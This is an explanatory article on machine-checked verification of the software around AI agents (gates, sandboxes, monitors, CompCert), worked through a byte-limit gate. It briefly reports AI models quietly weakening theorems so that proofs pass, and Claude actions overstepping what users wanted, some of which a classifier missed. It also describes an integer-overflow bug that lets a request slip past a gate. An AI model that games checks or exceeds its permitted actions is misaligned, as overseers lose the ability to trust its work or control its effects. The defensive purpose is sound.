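# Certifying the non-learned safety software around an AI model with end-to-end machine-checked proofs

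## The software around a model, and what it means to prove software correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that engineers have verified. The method requires such a statement and a program whose behaviour follows from rules that someone can read. Engineers can have both for the ordinary software around a large language model, but they have neither for the model itself. The surrounding software controls which of the model's outputs turn into deleted files or network traffic, so a proof about it could be useful even if the model stayed as opaque as it is now. An end-to-end proof would run from the statement of what the software must do down to the machine code that the processor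 executes.

### From the model's text to an effect

An AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, and calls everything except the model the harness. The eleven agents total about four million lines, and the smallest has roughly 100. "Wrapper" is a slightly narrower term for all the non-learned software between a model and the world, so it excludes any second model that a company has built into the harness as a reviewer.

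Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program crashes. The agent's software runs a loop. It assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, and determines whether the output is a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that the mainstream agent products share this loop in outline.

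The model outputs text, which does not change any files by itself. An output parser, the first ordinary code to handle the text, converts it into a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a file-reading tool and the path of a log file. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats this request as untrusted, however good the model is. The model has read files and command output, some of which a stranger may have written, so the request may reflect the stranger's instructions instead of the user's.

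The request then reaches the gate, a non-learned program that receives each action a model proposes and allows or refuses it by a fixed rule. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes such a gate as the layer between the agent and the external world, which looks up the capability a request needs and consults a policy. If the gate allows the request, the tool runner carries it out, and no file opens or packet leaves the machine before this step.

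The tool runner should work inside a sandbox, which is software or hardware that restricts a process to the resources granted to it. The operating system's mechanisms enforce this restriction, and the operating system in turn runs on the hardware. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex can write only in the current project's directory and has no network access. A gate handles tool names and arguments, so if a bug made the tool runner open a network connection that no request mentioned, only the sandbox could stop it.

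Not every product has all of these layers. Barbaste and colleagues found no operating-system isolation in the code of Hermes, one of the largest agents they studied. Hermes leaves isolation to whatever environment it runs in. The developers of another agent, Pi, deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

A monitor is a program that watches a system as it runs and steps in when a condition fails. A gate is a monitor that acts before the effect. Monitors can also keep a memory. The one in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) keeps a list of the tools an agent may still use, and reading untrusted material can remove tools from the list. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) labels files by sensitivity. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory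 over it, and then tries to upload the report again with the same command. The monitor allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the inventory's label stays with the copied data. To find out what a command does, the monitor first runs it in a disposable layer over the file system, and commits the changes only if the policy permits them.

### Learned reviewers inside the harness

In the simplest version of this stack, the model is the only learned part, but commercial products have also put learned models in the software around it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic's coding agent sorts actions into tiers in this mode. A fixed list allows tools that cannot modify anything, and a rule allows edits inside the project directory. All other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier that is itself a language model. At its introduction, the classifier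 let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted.

That figure is poor for a safety barrier, but it may still be good compared with relying on people to answer permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, while conceding that it "does not eliminate risk."

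Those percentages are error rates measured on a sample. They are the only kind of assurance a learned reviewer can have at present, because it follows no written rule that a proof could start from. The fixed lists that Claude Code applies before the classifier are ordinary code, so a proof can cover them. From here on, "gate" means a program of that kind.

### Why the model resists specification

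Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define a formal specification as a precise, mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do, and ask what that statement would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Nobody has defined "human" in terms of pixel values, which is why engineers trained a network for the job. Nor has anyone defined "a good explanation of why this program crashes" as a property of a string of characters. For tasks close to open conversation, Seshia and colleagues thought that writing a specification was "perhaps even impossible."

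Even if somebody did produce the statement, a second difficulty would remain. In an ordinary program, a reader can point to the line that compares a total with a limit. A model's behaviour comes out of arithmetic on trained numbers, called parameters, and no single parameter means anything a reader could check. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

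Researchers do prove things about small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, where the largest network had 138 million parameters, about one twenty-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The properties proved are narrow. For two small image classifiers, the tools had to show that the label stays the same when each colour value in a picture shifts by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Such a proof does not establish that the label is right, and these two classifiers label only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The tools may well improve fast, since the one that took second place was written in two months, mostly by an AI model. Even with faster tools, researchers would still lack a statement of what a good answer is.

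Trying every input is also infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only query the model cannot cover them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible inputs only ten fragments long.

Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the system around the learned part instead of the learned part itself. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and does not mention a neural network. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. The software through which a model acts is conventional, so people can specify it and prove things about it. Moon and Varshney accept that a rule about actions can cover a forbidden file or network address, but not whether the model's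 answers are true.

### A rule that someone can specify

The running example is a small gate that permits two tools, read_file and search, and refuses all others. Over one session, the requests it permits may send out at most 10,000 bytes in total. The total starts at zero. If a request would push it above 10,000, the gate refuses the request, no data leaves, and the total stays the same.

A functional specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must output or do for every input. For this gate, the input is a request and the number of bytes already sent, and the output is a decision and the new total. The specification must cover odd inputs too, such as a tool name with a stray capital letter or a request that declares an absurd size. It is possible to write because it doesn't have to define whether the agent read a sensible file or searched for anything useful.

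Suppose a programmer implements the byte limit in the obvious way, by adding the size of the new request to the running total and comparing the sum with 10,000. Tests with sizes of 0, 1, 9,999, 10,000, 10,001 and a million all pass. But the program stores its numbers in 32 bits, and they wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. If the total is 5,000 and a request declares 4,294,967,000 bytes, the sum wraps round to 4,704. This is below the limit, so the gate allows a transfer of more than four gigabytes.

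More tests might have caught this bug, but someone would have had to think of the right case. Testing every pair of total and size would take about 43 trillion tests, or about 500 days at a million tests a second, and would cover only a single decision in sessions that can vary endlessly. A proof can cover every total up to 10,000 and every size that fits in 32 bits without trying individual values. It requires the computed sum to equal the true sum. Because the two sometimes differ, the proof fails at the addition, which is where the bug is.

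The fix is to compare the size of the request with the remaining allowance, which is 10,000 minus the total. That subtraction cannot wrap around as long as the total never exceeds 10,000, which must be proved by induction. The total starts at zero. A permitted request adds no more than the remaining allowance, and a refused one adds nothing. So the total never exceeds 10,000, whatever sequence of requests a model produces.

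### Who checks the proof

An argument on paper can contain the same kinds of mistakes as the program it is about. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) is part of a proof assistant, a system such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language.

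It makes no difference, then, who wrote the proof. This matters because proofs about programs are long. Kleppmann gives 23 lines of proof for each line of code in seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. AI models have begun to take over writing these proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI coding agent produced 7,800 lines of proof about a compiler in roughly four days, while a comparable proof had taken its human author several months. The same essay warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The proof checker will accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem, so somebody has to read the theorem's statement to catch the change.

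The statement therefore belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. What else belongs there depends on how much of the software and hardware beneath the program the proof covers. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* lists only the specification and the proof checker, on the assumption that the program was translated by a verified compiler, one with its own proof of correctness. For a deployed gate, the list must also include at least the processor, which has to work as its manual describes.

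Published systems for agents rely on many more trusted components. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy language in Lean and proved general facts about it there, but they trust the operating system's kernel, the software that traces commands, the temporary file layer, the network proxy and the code that infers what a command did, along with Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. If the tracing software missed a network connection, data could leak even though every theorem about the policy remained true. Moon and Varshney trust their policy, their verification tool and its compiler, and the parser that turns the model's text into a request. They also assume complete mediation, meaning that every effect the model can have on the world passes through the gate. They do not need to trust the model, because their proof covers any action it might request.

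Their proof also doesn't cover the Python runtime or anything below it, even though the verification tool translates the verified program into Python. The byte-counting gate is simple enough that a stronger proof may be possible. Can one theorem, with every step checked by a proof assistant's kernel, show that the gate's machine code enforces the rule about two tools and 10,000 bytes for every sequence of requests? If so, what would that theorem establish about the whole system, in which the gate is one layer and the model is another?

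## Proving that a C program meets its specification

The first step towards such a theorem is a proof about the source code. The gate can be written in C, as the seL4 kernel is. In the version below, a parser has already turned the tool's name into a number, and `g->used` holds the number of bytes the session has sent.

```c
struct gate { unsigned int used; };

int allow(struct gate *g, unsigned int tool, unsigned int n) {
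    unsigned int u;
    if (tool != READ_FILE && tool != SEARCH) return 0;
    u = g->used;
    if (u + n <= 10000) {
        g->used = u + n;
        return 1;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The function returns 1 to allow a request and 0 to refuse it. An `unsigned int` has 32 bits on most current machines, so this code has the wrap-around bug described earlier. Suppose the session has sent 9,000 bytes and the model requests a transfer of 4,294,960,000 bytes. The computed sum wraps to 1,704, so the gate allows the transfer and stores 1,704 as the new total. The remaining allowance grows from 1,000 bytes to 8,296.

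None of this breaks the rules of C, which defines unsigned arithmetic as wrapping. A correct compiler reproduces the wrapping in machine code, so a proof about the compiler would not reveal the bug. A proof of memory safety would also succeed despite the bug, because the function touches only the memory it should. In *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, Appel argues that safety alone is too weak for protection mechanisms and that they need proofs of functional correctness.

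### Hoare triples

Hoare logic, which dates from 1969, is a set of rules for proving things about programs of this kind. A Hoare triple, written {P} c {Q}, means that if condition P holds before the code c runs, and c finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Each kind of statement has its own rule. The rule for two statements in a row lets a proof derive the triple below the line from the two above it:

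```
{P} c1 {Q}      {Q} c2 {R}
--------------------------
      {P} c1; c2 {R}
```

For an `if` statement, the proof splits into two cases, one with the added assumption that the test was true and the other that it was false.

Here, used is the gate's total before a call and used′ is the total after it. The precondition is that used lies between 0 and 10,000. The postcondition is the same as the functional specification. If the tool is one of the two permitted ones and used + n ≤ 10,000, the function returns 1 and used′ = used + n. Otherwise it returns 0 and used′ = used. The sums use mathematical integers, so they never wrap.

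On the branch where the gate allows the request, the test has established only that (used + n) mod 2<sup>32</sup> ≤ 10,000, but the postcondition requires used + n ≤ 10,000. The first inequality does not imply the second, as the numbers above show, so no proof exists. Anyone attempting the proof gets stuck at this step, where they can see both inequalities.

With the repaired test, `n <= 10000 - u`, the triple for the whole function is provable:

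```
{ 0 ≤ used ≤ 10,000  and  0 ≤ n < 2^32 }
      result = allow(g, tool, n)
{ (result, used′) = spec(used, tool, n)  and  0 ≤ used′ ≤ 10,000 }
```

Here spec is the mathematical function that the postcondition describes. The bound on the total appears in both the precondition and the postcondition, so the triple contains the induction step for proving that the total stays within the limit. Such a bound is an invariant, meaning that if it holds before a call, it also holds after the call.

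The repaired test depends on this invariant. If the total were ever 10,001, the subtraction would wrap to 4,294,967,295 and the gate would allow a request of any size. So it matters whether other code in the program could change the total.

### Separation logic

C makes that question hard because two pointers with different names can hold the same address. If `buf->len` and `g->used` occupy the same memory, a write to `buf->len` in another function also changes the gate's total. A proof in plain Hoare logic has to exclude such overlaps explicitly, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the size of the program.

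Separation logic, introduced in 2001, is a variant of Hoare logic whose notation handles this. The points-to assertion a ↦ v means that address a holds the value v. The separating conjunction P \* Q means that memory divides into two parts with no address in common, with P true of one and Q true of the other. So the assertion a ↦ 9,000 \* b ↦ 12 already implies that a and b are different addresses.

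This makes it possible to reason about a piece of code using only the memory it works on. The frame rule then extends the result to the rest:

```
    {P} c {Q}
-----------------
{P * F} c {Q * F}
```

F can be any claim about separate memory, provided it does not mention local variables that c changes. As *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC* (Beringer, Petcher and colleagues, 2015) explains, the rule is justified because a proved triple guarantees that the code stays within its footprint, the memory that its precondition describes. The code cannot read, modify or free any other memory that existed before it ran.

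If the parser has a proved triple about its own buffer, it does not change the gate's total, and nobody has to write a separate proof about the two together. The guarantee covers only code with such a proof. If the gate shares a process with an unverified C library, a stray write in that library could still set the total to 10,001.

Callers of the gate shouldn't need to know how it stores its data. A representation predicate hides this by relating a C data structure to a mathematical value. For the gate, the value can be the list s of all requests allowed so far:

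```
gate(s, g)  =  (g->used ↦ total(s))  and  total(s) ≤ 10,000
```

The specification of `allow` can now refer only to s. An allowed request adds an entry to the list, and a refused one leaves it unchanged. The list exists only in the proof, since the C program stores a single number.

*Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (Ye, Green and colleagues, 2017) uses the same technique for a random-number generator. Its predicate includes numerical bounds on a counter inside the generator. Only the proofs of the library's own functions unfold the predicate's definition, and client code is supposed to access the structure through those functions.

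### Loops

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow it statement by statement. Someone has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds before every pass. To prove the invariant, it is enough to show that it holds at the start and that any single pass preserves it.

*Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (Wils and Jacobs, 2021) includes a program that sets x to 32,767 and subtracts 1 while x is greater than 0. The loop invariant is 0 ≤ x. When the loop stops, x is not greater than 0, so by the invariant x must be 0. The proof checks the loop body once, although the program runs it 32,767 times.

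The loop that feeds requests to the gate is nearly as easy, because the predicate gate(s, g) can serve as its invariant. Optimised code can be much harder. O'Connor and Poelstra verified a function from libsecp256k1, the C library that Bitcoin uses for digital signatures, in *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation* (2025). One of its loops carries out 62 steps of an algorithm in batches. The code postpones some updates to the next pass, so after i steps the variables may not hold the values the algorithm prescribes, which rules out the obvious invariant. The invariant that works allows three of the variables to be off by a factor of 2<sup>j</sup>, for some j no greater than i. O'Connor and Poelstra regard finding such invariants as the essentially hard part of software verification.

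They also point out that their proof is limited because Verifiable C, the logic they used, has only triples of the kind defined above, which guarantee nothing about code that never finishes. They proved that an assertion in the code limiting the main loop's counter to 12 never fails, and checked by inspection that the other loops end. The lack of a full termination proof seems tolerable for a gate, because a gate that hangs before deciding does not let the request through, although the agent stops working.

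### The Verified Software Toolchain

Real C has many more side conditions than the rules above suggest. For example, reading an uninitialised variable is an error, and so is comparing certain pointers into different objects. If a program logic overlooked one of these conditions, people could use the logic to prove false statements about real programs.

The Verified Software Toolchain (VST), which runs inside Rocq, addresses this with another proof. Its separation logic, Verifiable C, covers a large subset of C. *Verification of a Cryptographic Primitive* (Appel, 2015) describes the soundness theorem, which states that anything proved about a program in Verifiable C is true when the program runs according to a formal definition of C. The verified compiler CompCert uses the same definition. Signed numbers wrap under that definition, but Verifiable C still treats signed overflow as an error,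 so the user has to prove that it does not occur. Unsigned wrapping is legal under both, so the gate's bug can be found only by checking the code against its specification.

In a VST proof, a tool first translates the C file into a syntax tree in Rocq. The user then writes a specification for each function, with a precondition and a postcondition. Each condition describes facts about mathematical values, the values of the C variables, and the contents of memory. Proof commands move through the function one statement at a time and compute what must be true after each. The user supplies the loop invariants and the mathematical arguments, and Rocq's kernel checks the finished proof.

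O'Connor and Poelstra illustrate this with a short function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. The product can need 128 bits, so the function returns the lower half and writes the upper half to an address that the caller provides. After the commands had processed every statement, two goals remained. The returned value had to equal a × b modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, and the memory at the given address had to hold a × b divided by 2<sup>64</sup>, rounded down. Both are plain arithmetic, but the proofs fill most of a page. Much of the effort in the project went into goals like these, and O'Connor and Poelstra discovered only afterwards that an optional Rocq feature might have handled many of them automatically. The goals for the repaired gate are simple inequalities, so they should need far less work.

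### Four proofs about cryptographic code

Appel used VST to verify OpenSSL's implementation of SHA-256, a function that computes a 256-bit fingerprint of any message. The C program has about 235 lines. Its functional specification, a translation of the US government standard into Rocq, has 169 lines. Another 247 lines specify how each C function and its data structures correspond to the mathematics. The proof takes about 6,500 lines, or roughly 28 for each line of C, and Rocq took 43 minutes to check it. Appel called this "simply too much work" and suspected that a proof of 2,000 lines was possible.

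One of the functions he verified closely resembles the gate. It keeps a running count of the message's length in bits, as a 64-bit number in two 32-bit halves. When it adds to the lower half, it checks whether the result is smaller than the old value. If so, the addition has wrapped, and the function carries 1 into the upper half. This wrapping is intended, and the specification requires the two halves together to represent the true sum, as long as that sum fits in 64 bits. The function is ten lines of C and its proof is 229, which may be a fair guide to the size of a proof for the gate.

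Appel himself raises the objection that a 416-line specification may be no easier to trust than the 235-line SHA-256 program it describes. He answers that people can prove further theorems about a specification and can test it, as he did by running an equivalent program inside Rocq. These are good reasons, but people still need to read the specification. That is easier for the gate than for SHA-256, because the gate's rule fits in a few lines.

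Beringer and colleagues went on to verify OpenSSL's HMAC, which combines a secret key with SHA-256 so that the recipient of a message can confirm who sent it. The 134 lines of C required 533 lines of specification and 2,832 lines of proof. That is about 21 lines of proof per line of code, close to the 23 that Kleppmann gives for seL4. The specification requires the key, the message and the output to occupy separate memory, and guarantees that the function leaves the key and the message unchanged.

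Ye and colleagues proved that the mbedTLS library's C code for HMAC-DRBG computes what the standard prescribes. HMAC-DRBG is a standard method that uses HMAC to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of unpredictable bits. A separate theorem about whether the bits are unpredictable starts from the mathematical description of the method, not from the C code. The proof about the code is about 10,200 lines long. Someone new to Verifiable C wrote most of it in one person-month, and connecting it to the other proofs took about another month.

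The function that O'Connor and Poelstra verified computes modular inverses, a kind of division that digital signatures require. Under its specification, if the modulus m is an odd prime below 2<sup>256</sup> and x is at least 0 and less than m, the array that held x ends up holding the inverse of x, and all other memory the specification covers stays the same. They found no bugs but had what they call a "close call." The code stores large signed numbers in arrays and shortens the arrays as the numbers shrink. An array of a given length can represent one more negative number than positive numbers, just as eight bits can hold −128 but not +128. The library's documentation showed only that the numbers never grow in size, which would still allow a step to turn the most negative number into its positive counterpart and overflow. O'Connor and Poelstra had to prove a sharper bound to rule out this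 case, which random testing would have had essentially no chance of reaching.

### What the proofs leave out

All four teams changed the C code before verifying it. Appel expanded OpenSSL's macros to obtain a version for SHA-256 alone, and split statements so that each assignment accesses memory at most once. The gate above follows this style, which is why it copies `g->used` into `u`. Beringer and colleagues chose OpenSSL 0.9.1c, released in March 1999, because later versions added a system of interchangeable "engines" that would have complicated the proof. O'Connor and Poelstra replaced two assignments of whole structures with a subroutine that copies them field by field.

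These edits look harmless, except for one by Ye and colleagues, who removed the keyword `volatile` from the mbedTLS code because Verifiable C cannot be used to reason about it. The code clears an array after its last use, and `volatile` stops the compiler from deleting this step as pointless. Without the keyword, a compiler may delete the step and leave the old contents in memory, and every theorem about the program's output would still be true.

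These proofs don't cover timing either. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the constant-time policy that cryptographers use instead, which treats the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access as visible to an attacker and requires that none of them depend on secrets. O'Connor and Poelstra verified the variable-time version of the function, which Bitcoin's library uses to check a signature after producing it. Their proof does not cover the constant-time version that the library uses for signing.

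Developers writing a new gate can avoid most of the edits by using the supported subset of C from the start. They would still have to make sure that the program they deploy is the one the proof covers, and not an earlier or more convenient version.

### The cost of a proof now

Writing thousands of lines of proof has become easier since 2015. For example, *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that AI agents used VST to verify functions from a widely used compression library, against models and specifications that people had approved.

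A larger project, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), covered the whole kernel of xv6, a small operating system, down to the bytes of its compiled image. The work took 102 days, including building a new separation logic. AI agents helped write the proofs and intermediate specifications, but the researchers planned the work in detail, helped design the specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of the paper. Writing the proof should therefore no longer be the main obstacle for a gate of a dozen lines.

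### Proof by automatic solver

Many verification projects use automated tools instead of step-by-step proofs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus is a verifier for Rust, and Frama-C is a set of tools for C. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code. As *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) describes for Verus, the tool turns these annotations into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples.

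This can save a lot of work, but someone still has to find the invariants. In one Dafny example in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an AI model's sorting program failed verification until a second model added a single invariant, which stated that no element already placed is larger than any element still to be placed.

The saving in effort comes with a larger trusted base. Wils and Jacobs ask what a user can conclude when VeriFast, a solver-based verifier for C, reports "0 errors found." The user has to trust VeriFast's own code, the SMT solver, and VeriFast's interpretation of C, which may differ from the compiler's. For instance, VeriFast relies on a correct rule about when the quotient of two integers fits in an integer, but never checks a proof of it. With Verus, the user has to trust the specification, the verifier, the solver, and the Rust compiler, according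 to wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a set of notes on a talk.

Passing the formulas to Rocq removes only part of this trust. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) shows a formula that Frama-C generated for a short function from the Linux kernel. It contains Frama-C's own model of memory and rules for integer overflow. A Rocq proof confirms that the formula is true, but not that Frama-C produced the right formula for the C program.

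Rocq itself can have bugs. Appel recounts that in December 2013 users of the then-current version derived a contradiction from an axiom that VST's soundness proof relied on. The cause was a bug in the code that checks whether functions terminate. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a bug like this could let someone prove a false theorem. Still, many projects share Rocq's kernel, and its roughly 10,000 lines are less code to scrutinize than a verifier and a solver together.

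Solvers may also be less convenient for AI models than their automation suggests. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) asked an AI agent to build an interpreter for 47 processor instructions, once in Rocq and once in Dafny. The agent finished the Rocq version within 30 minutes but did not finish the Dafny version. Rocq showed exactly which goal remained unproved, whereas Dafny's solver often just timed out. This was a single comparison, though the liblzma project reports a similar experience.

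Wils and Jacobs extended VeriFast to export a Rocq proof after each successful run. The proof uses the same definition of C as CompCert. Users keep the convenience of a solver, and if Rocq accepts the proof, they don't have to trust VeriFast or its solver. The extension is a prototype that handles only programs with a single function and no arguments, so it could not yet certify even the gate.

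## From C to machine code: a verified compiler, or a proof about the binary itself

The triple for the repaired gate is about C, but the processor runs machine code, and the compiler that produces it can have bugs. A single wrong instruction could break the gate. If the compiler used a signed comparison where the C code has an unsigned one, a request for 4,294,960,000 bytes would count as −7,296 and pass the test. Leroy observes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that compiler bugs have a low impact on software that is only tested, because the tests run the compiled code and should expose the compiler's errors along with the programmer's. A proof about the source code does not expose the compiler's errors.

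Engineers can prove once that the compiler is correct for every program it translates, or they can leave the compiler untrusted and prove their theorem about the binary, the machine code it produces.

### What a verified compiler preserves

CompCert, the compiler that Leroy describes, translates a large subset of C into assembly language, the readable form of machine code. Its correctness theorem compares the observable behaviours of the source and compiled programs. A behaviour consists of the system calls a program makes and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". Going wrong means performing an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. Below, S ⇓ B means that the source program S can run with behaviour B, and T is the compiled program.

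The strictest requirement would be that S and T have exactly the same behaviours. Leroy rejects it as unusable. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and the compiler picks one, so T may have fewer behaviours than S. An optimiser may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, and then T runs normally where S would have gone wrong. The usable requirement allows for both:

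```
S is safe   ⟹   for every behaviour B:  if T ⇓ B, then S ⇓ B
```

A source program S is safe if none of its behaviours goes wrong, meaning that it has no undefined behaviour. If S is safe, every behaviour of the compiled code is one that S allows. This is a case of refinement, in which the more abstract of two descriptions of a system permits everything that the more concrete one does.

Suppose someone has proved that S is safe and that all its behaviours satisfy a specification. By the theorem, every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S, so T satisfies the specification too and does not go wrong. This argument works for any specification of the program's behaviour, so one proof about the compiler can serve every program and every property of its behaviour.

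This protection doesn't extend to anything outside a behaviour. The return value of `allow` is invisible from outside the program, so a specification for the compiled gate has to be about the data the whole program sends. Running time and the old contents of memory aren't part of a behaviour either. Because old memory contents are excluded, a correct compiler could still delete the step that clears an array in the mbedTLS code once Ye and colleagues had removed the keyword `volatile`.

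A verified compiler may also refuse to compile a program. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reported an error would satisfy the definition, though it would be useless. Ordinary testing is needed to check whether the compiler succeeds on useful programs.

### The condition about undefined behaviour

The C standard leaves many operations undefined, and compilers may assume that they never happen. Suppose the gate stored its numbers as signed integers, and the programmer tried to catch wrap-around with an extra test:

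```c
if (u + n < u) return 0;      /* the sum has wrapped */
if (u + n <= 10000) { ... }   /* allow the request */
```

In ordinary arithmetic, u + n is less than u only if n is negative. Standard C leaves signed overflow undefined, so its rules allow an optimising compiler such as GCC to replace the first test with `n < 0`. If the session has sent 5,000 bytes and a request declares 2,147,483,000, the request passes this test. The sum then wraps to a large negative number on common processors, and the gate allows a transfer of two gigabytes.

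CompCert defines the result of signed overflow, so it has to preserve the effect of the extra test. It also fixes the sizes of types and the order of evaluation. Reading through a null pointer or outside an array still counts as going wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover a program that does either.

A VST proof establishes the missing condition, because a proved triple guarantees that the code does not go wrong when started in a state that meets the precondition. But the condition applies to the whole program. If the gate shares a process with an unverified parser, and some model output makes the parser read past the end of its buffer, the program is not safe and the compiler's theorem no longer covers the gate.

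### Proving one pass by simulation

Leroy restricts the proof to deterministic programs and environments, in which S and T each have exactly one behaviour. It is then enough to prove the theorem in the other direction, that if S has a behaviour that does not go wrong, T has it too. T has no other behaviour, so the original statement follows. This direction is easier to prove because the proof can follow the source program one step at a time and show what the compiled program does for each step.

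A proof of this kind is called a simulation. It uses a relation between the states of the source program and those of the compiled program. The starting states must be related, and whenever the source takes a step from a related state, the compiled program must be able to reach a related state again in zero or more steps, making the same system calls.

One of CompCert's smallest passes is branch tunnelling, which removes jumps that lead only to other jumps. In the gate, an earlier pass might have left code like that on the left, where r is the remaining allowance:

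```
before                              after
1: if n > r goto 2 else goto 3      1: if n > r goto 4 else goto 3
2: goto 4                           2: goto 4
3: allow the request                3: allow the request
4: refuse the request               4: refuse the request
```

Let D(L) be the line that execution reaches from line L by following plain jumps. Here D(2) = 4, and D(L) = L for every other line. The pass replaces each destination L with D(L). The proof relates the two programs as follows: when the old program is at line L, the new one is at line D(L), with the same registers and memory.

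If the old program is at a line L that is not a plain jump, then D(L) is L, so both programs are at the same line and do the same thing to the same values. If the old program continues at L′, the new one continues at D(L′), and the states are still related. For a refused request, the old program goes from line 1 to line 2, while the new one goes from line 1 to line 4, which is D(2).

When the old program is at a plain jump from L to L′, following jumps from either line ends at the same place, so D(L) and D(L′) are equal. The new program is already at D(L′), so it does nothing, and the states are again related.

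This leaves a loophole for infinite loops. If the old program reached the line `5: goto 5`, it would run forever, but a proof that matched each of its steps with no step at all would accept a new program that stopped. So the proof also needs a number that falls whenever the new program takes no step. The number of plain jumps between L and D(L) works, because it drops by one with each skipped jump and cannot fall below zero. No such number exists for a cycle of jumps, so the pass has to leave at least one jump in the cycle for the new program to execute. The proof then guarantees that a gate that hangs in the source also hangs after compilation, and cannot fall through to the line that allows the request.

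Most passes need a looser relation than equality of registers and memory. In CompCert's definition of C, each local variable has its own block of memory. The gate never takes the address of `u`, so a later pass can move `u` into a register. The relation must then require the register to hold the value that the memory block held. Leroy and his colleagues found that many translations textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

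The version Leroy describes has 14 passes and eight formally defined intermediate languages. The theorems about individual passes combine because refinement is transitive. If each of two consecutive passes produces code that does only what its input allows, then the code from the second pass does only what the input to the first allows.

For some optimisations, CompCert instead uses unproved code to transform the program, then runs a checker that compares the result with the original. The checker is proved to accept only correct results, and compilation stops if it rejects one. This saves work when an optimisation is much more complicated than the check, as with reordering instructions for speed.

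### Bugs found in CompCert, and what it still trusts

In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs free of undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code. In about six CPU-years of testing CompCert, they found no wrong-code errors in its verified middle part, although the other compilers had bugs in the corresponding part.

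Researchers have found errors in CompCert's unproved parts. One came from its formal description of PowerPC, one of the processors it targeted. The description set no limit on the size of a constant inside certain instructions, so the compiler could emit a constant too large to fit. The assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, rejected it.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where such errors could still come from. The theorem connects a definition of C to a definition of assembly language, both written by people. As the PowerPC bug showed, the theorem can hold even when the assembly definition misdescribes the processor.

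Some stages lie outside the theorem. In Leroy's version they were the parser and type-checker at one end, and the printer, assembler and linker at the other. Parser bugs are less of a worry if VST and the compiler work from the same syntax tree. If the parser misread `<=` as `<`, both would receive the misread program, and the VST proof would either fail or correctly describe what the machine runs. This doesn't work for assembler and linker bugs, because no proved stage comes after them.

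CompCert's developers wrote most of it in Rocq. Rocq's extractor removes the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml, so users have to trust both the extractor and the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code, but they add that CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, which therefore gets little testing elsewhere.

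A subtler problem arises where the Rocq code calls handwritten OCaml code. A Rocq function always returns the same value for the same argument, but an OCaml function can keep a hidden counter and return a different value each time. Monniaux and Boulmé give a short example in which two calls are provably equal in Rocq but return different values in the extracted program. CompCert's register allocator, which assigns variables to registers, is handwritten OCaml code called from Rocq. CompCert does not assume that the allocator's results are correct, but the allocator has a few global variables, and Monniaux and Boulmé thought it might return different results for the same input.

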